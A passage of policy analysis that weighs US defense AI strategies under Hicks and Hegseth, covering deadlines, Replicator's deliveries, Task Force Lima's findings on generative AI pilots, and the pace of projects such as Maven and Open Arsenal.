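Comparing the two strategies' records on deadlines is less fair to Hegseth than it first appears, because the 2023 strategy set so few that the department could hardly miss one. Hicks did set a clear date for Replicator, but the military received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Hegseth's memo set deadlines, such as 9 July, that outsiders can at least ask about.

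The department was more open about some disappointments before 2026. In December 2024, the CDAO published Task Force Lima's finding that most of the military's generative AI pilots would struggle to grow. The office doesn't appear to have published anything as frank about the seven projects. But the earlier leadership could be secretive too, and the exact number of systems delivered under Replicator is still classified.

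Eleven months is also a short time to judge the more ambitious projects. Maven began in April 2017, and Feinberg ordered the department to make it a permanent program almost nine years later. Open Arsenal or Ender's Foundry could still become important, although Hegseth chose these projects to show that military AI no longer has to take that long.
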